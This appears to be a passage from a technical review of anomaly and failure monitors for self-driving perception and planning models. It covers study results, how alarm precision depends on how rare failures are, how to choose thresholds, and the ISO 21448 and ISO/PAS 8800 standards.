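Wang and colleagues report that the whole system found 90.5% of "potential unsafe scenarios", a category that includes every unfamiliar scenario, even if the car drove through it without a violation. The figure measures only recall, so it doesn't account for false alarms.

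*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) adds two modules to the encoder of a model that predicts where other road users will go. A Gaussian mixture model detects unfamiliar scenes, and a trained network estimates the prediction error in familiar ones. On the Shifts dataset, the combination improved on earlier methods by 2.8% for detecting unfamiliar scenes and by 10.1% for estimating uncertainty.

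This division of tasks is consistent with what Advani and colleagues found in VAD, where a trained probe predicted errors but novelty scores didn't. An engineer who wants to detect both unfamiliar scenes and bad plans will probably need two scores. *REDOUBT* reports an improvement over earlier methods, but that doesn't show how much information the internal features add beyond the car's state and predicted paths.

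Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, predicted disengagements, in which a self-driving system has to hand control back to a person, without access to the system's internals. A classifier was right 78.8% of the time using sequences of vehicle state, such as speed and steering angle, and 79.6% using planned paths. Camera images raised this to 85.1%, and combining all three gave 89.1%. Even seven seconds ahead, the combined monitor detected over 86% of disengagements with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Unlike in the audit, the scene added information here, but that information came from camera images rather than the driving model's features.

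### How many alarms are right

A false-alarm rate of 15%, or even 5%, is high for a monitor that runs all day. Many novelty monitors set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on familiar images, so 5% of familiar frames set off the alarm. At 30 frames a second, that is 5,400 false alarms an hour.

The flagged frames usually come in groups because neighbouring frames look alike. If each group lasted a second, there would be 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. A driver would soon ignore them, and a car that braked for each one would be dangerous.

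Precision drops when unfamiliar frames are rare, as it does with rare failures. If b is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor flags 97% of unfamiliar frames, the rate that the 2018 reconstruction score reached on night images. In 100,000 frames, or just under an hour of recording, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor flags 97 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar frames, or 4,995. Only 97 of the 5,092 flagged frames, about 2%, are unfamiliar.

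Raising the threshold helps, but some unfamiliar frames then go undetected. The recall figures below are invented, apart from the first.

| Threshold (percentile of familiar frames) | Unfamiliar frames caught, of 100 | Familiar frames flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 97 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 99th | 85 | 999 | 8% |
| 99.9th | 60 | 100 | 38% |

When the audit's best planner monitor rejected 20% of frames, about 89% of the rejected frames were failures. But failures made up 31% of all frames in that test. The monitor rejected 57% of the failures and 3.3% of the other frames. By the same calculation, if these rates stayed the same but failures fell to one frame in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the rejected frames would be failures. AUROC doesn't show this drop because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

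A precision of 2% is too low for an alarm that stops the car, but it can be acceptable when false alarms do little harm. For example, an engineer looking for unfamiliar scenes in recorded drives would have to check about 1,000 random frames to find one, but only about 52 flagged frames.

### Choosing the threshold

The engineer should choose the threshold on data that is used neither to fit the monitor nor for the final test. Advani and colleagues split the training data by recording, so that all frames from one recording stayed together. They fitted the novelty scores on 90% of the recordings, chose the thresholds on the other 10% and used the validation data only for the results. If they had split neighbouring frames between the two sets, the data for choosing thresholds would have contained near-copies of the frames used for fitting, and the thresholds would probably have been too low.

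The threshold for the novelty scores was the one with the highest Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. This is reasonable for comparing monitors but poor for setting an alarm in a car, because J doesn't depend on how rare failures are. Suppose one threshold has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and another has 60% and 1%. The first has the higher J (0.70 against 0.59). In 100,000 frames with 100 failures, it catches 30 more failures but raises about 19,000 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a failure is more than about 630 times as bad as a false alarm.

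At the thresholds used in the lane-map tests, the monitor that used the predicted lanes flagged 33% of all frames, and the two novelty scores on camera features flagged 29% and 50%. The predicted-lane monitor did separate worse maps from better ones, since the average lane error was 0.65 m in the frames it flagged and 0.43 m in the rest. But a car that slowed down for every one of its alarms would do so for a third of the drive.

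In their lane-map results, Advani and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of frames that the monitor flags. In their planner results, they use it for the share that the monitor keeps, as does most work on rejecting predictions. Readers should therefore check which share a paper reports.

An engineer can set an alarm for a car as follows. The numbers are examples.

1. Decide what the alarm will do and how often it can safely be wrong. Saving a recording might be acceptable 20 times an hour, and slowing down once in ten hours.
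2. Divide the recordings by whole drives into three parts, one to train the monitor, one to set the threshold and one for the final test. All three need bends, junctions, different weather and different times of day.
3. Decide how to combine frames, for example by sounding the alarm when 10 of the last 15 are above the threshold. This removes many brief false alarms but adds a delay, which has to be short enough for the car to respond.
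4. On the second part of the data, find the lowest threshold that stays within the limit on false alarms. Resample whole drives to see how much it varies. If one drive into low sun determines the threshold, collect more data.
5. Keep the threshold fixed and run the monitor once on the test drives.
6. Repeat the procedure whenever the driving model, the camera or the monitor changes, because the same threshold may then have a different false-alarm rate.

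Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many hours of driving. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 30 hours, its true rate is probably below one per ten hours. If it raises none in only three hours, the rate is probably below one per hour.

The final report should give the share of driving rejected and the failure rate in the driving that remains, so that readers can judge whether the alarm is worth having. For example, an alarm might reject 2% of driving time and reduce failures in the rest from 1.0 to 0.6 per hour. Rejecting 2% at random would leave the rate at 1.0. The report should also give these figures for a monitor that uses only the car's state and output and rejects the same share of driving. If that monitor also reduces the rate to 0.6, the latent features have added nothing useful.

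### What the safety standards ask

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't adequate for the situation. An example is a camera that can't detect lane markings against a low sun. Under the standard, manufacturers are expected to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, provide evidence that the remaining risk is within that limit, and keep looking for new hazards after the car goes on sale. A latent monitor can help reduce the risk or find new hazards, but the standard doesn't require one or set a minimum detection rate.

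ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to train and test them, and measures to keep them safe in use. It leaves the choice of monitor and threshold to the manufacturer, who must justify both in the safety case.

*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) calls ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262 inadequate for AI because AI systems are probabilistic. Chen and Wang finished this master's thesis in September 2024, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. They propose a monitor that measures how far an object detector's internal features are from those of its training images. In the CARLA simulator, the detector's performance generally fell as this distance grew, but they did not test the monitor on a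 real car.

That correlation would be only a small part of a safety case. A manufacturer would also have to show how often the monitor misses a dangerous situation, whether the car can respond safely in the time left after an alarm, and whether false alarms create new hazards, such as sudden braking in front of a truck.
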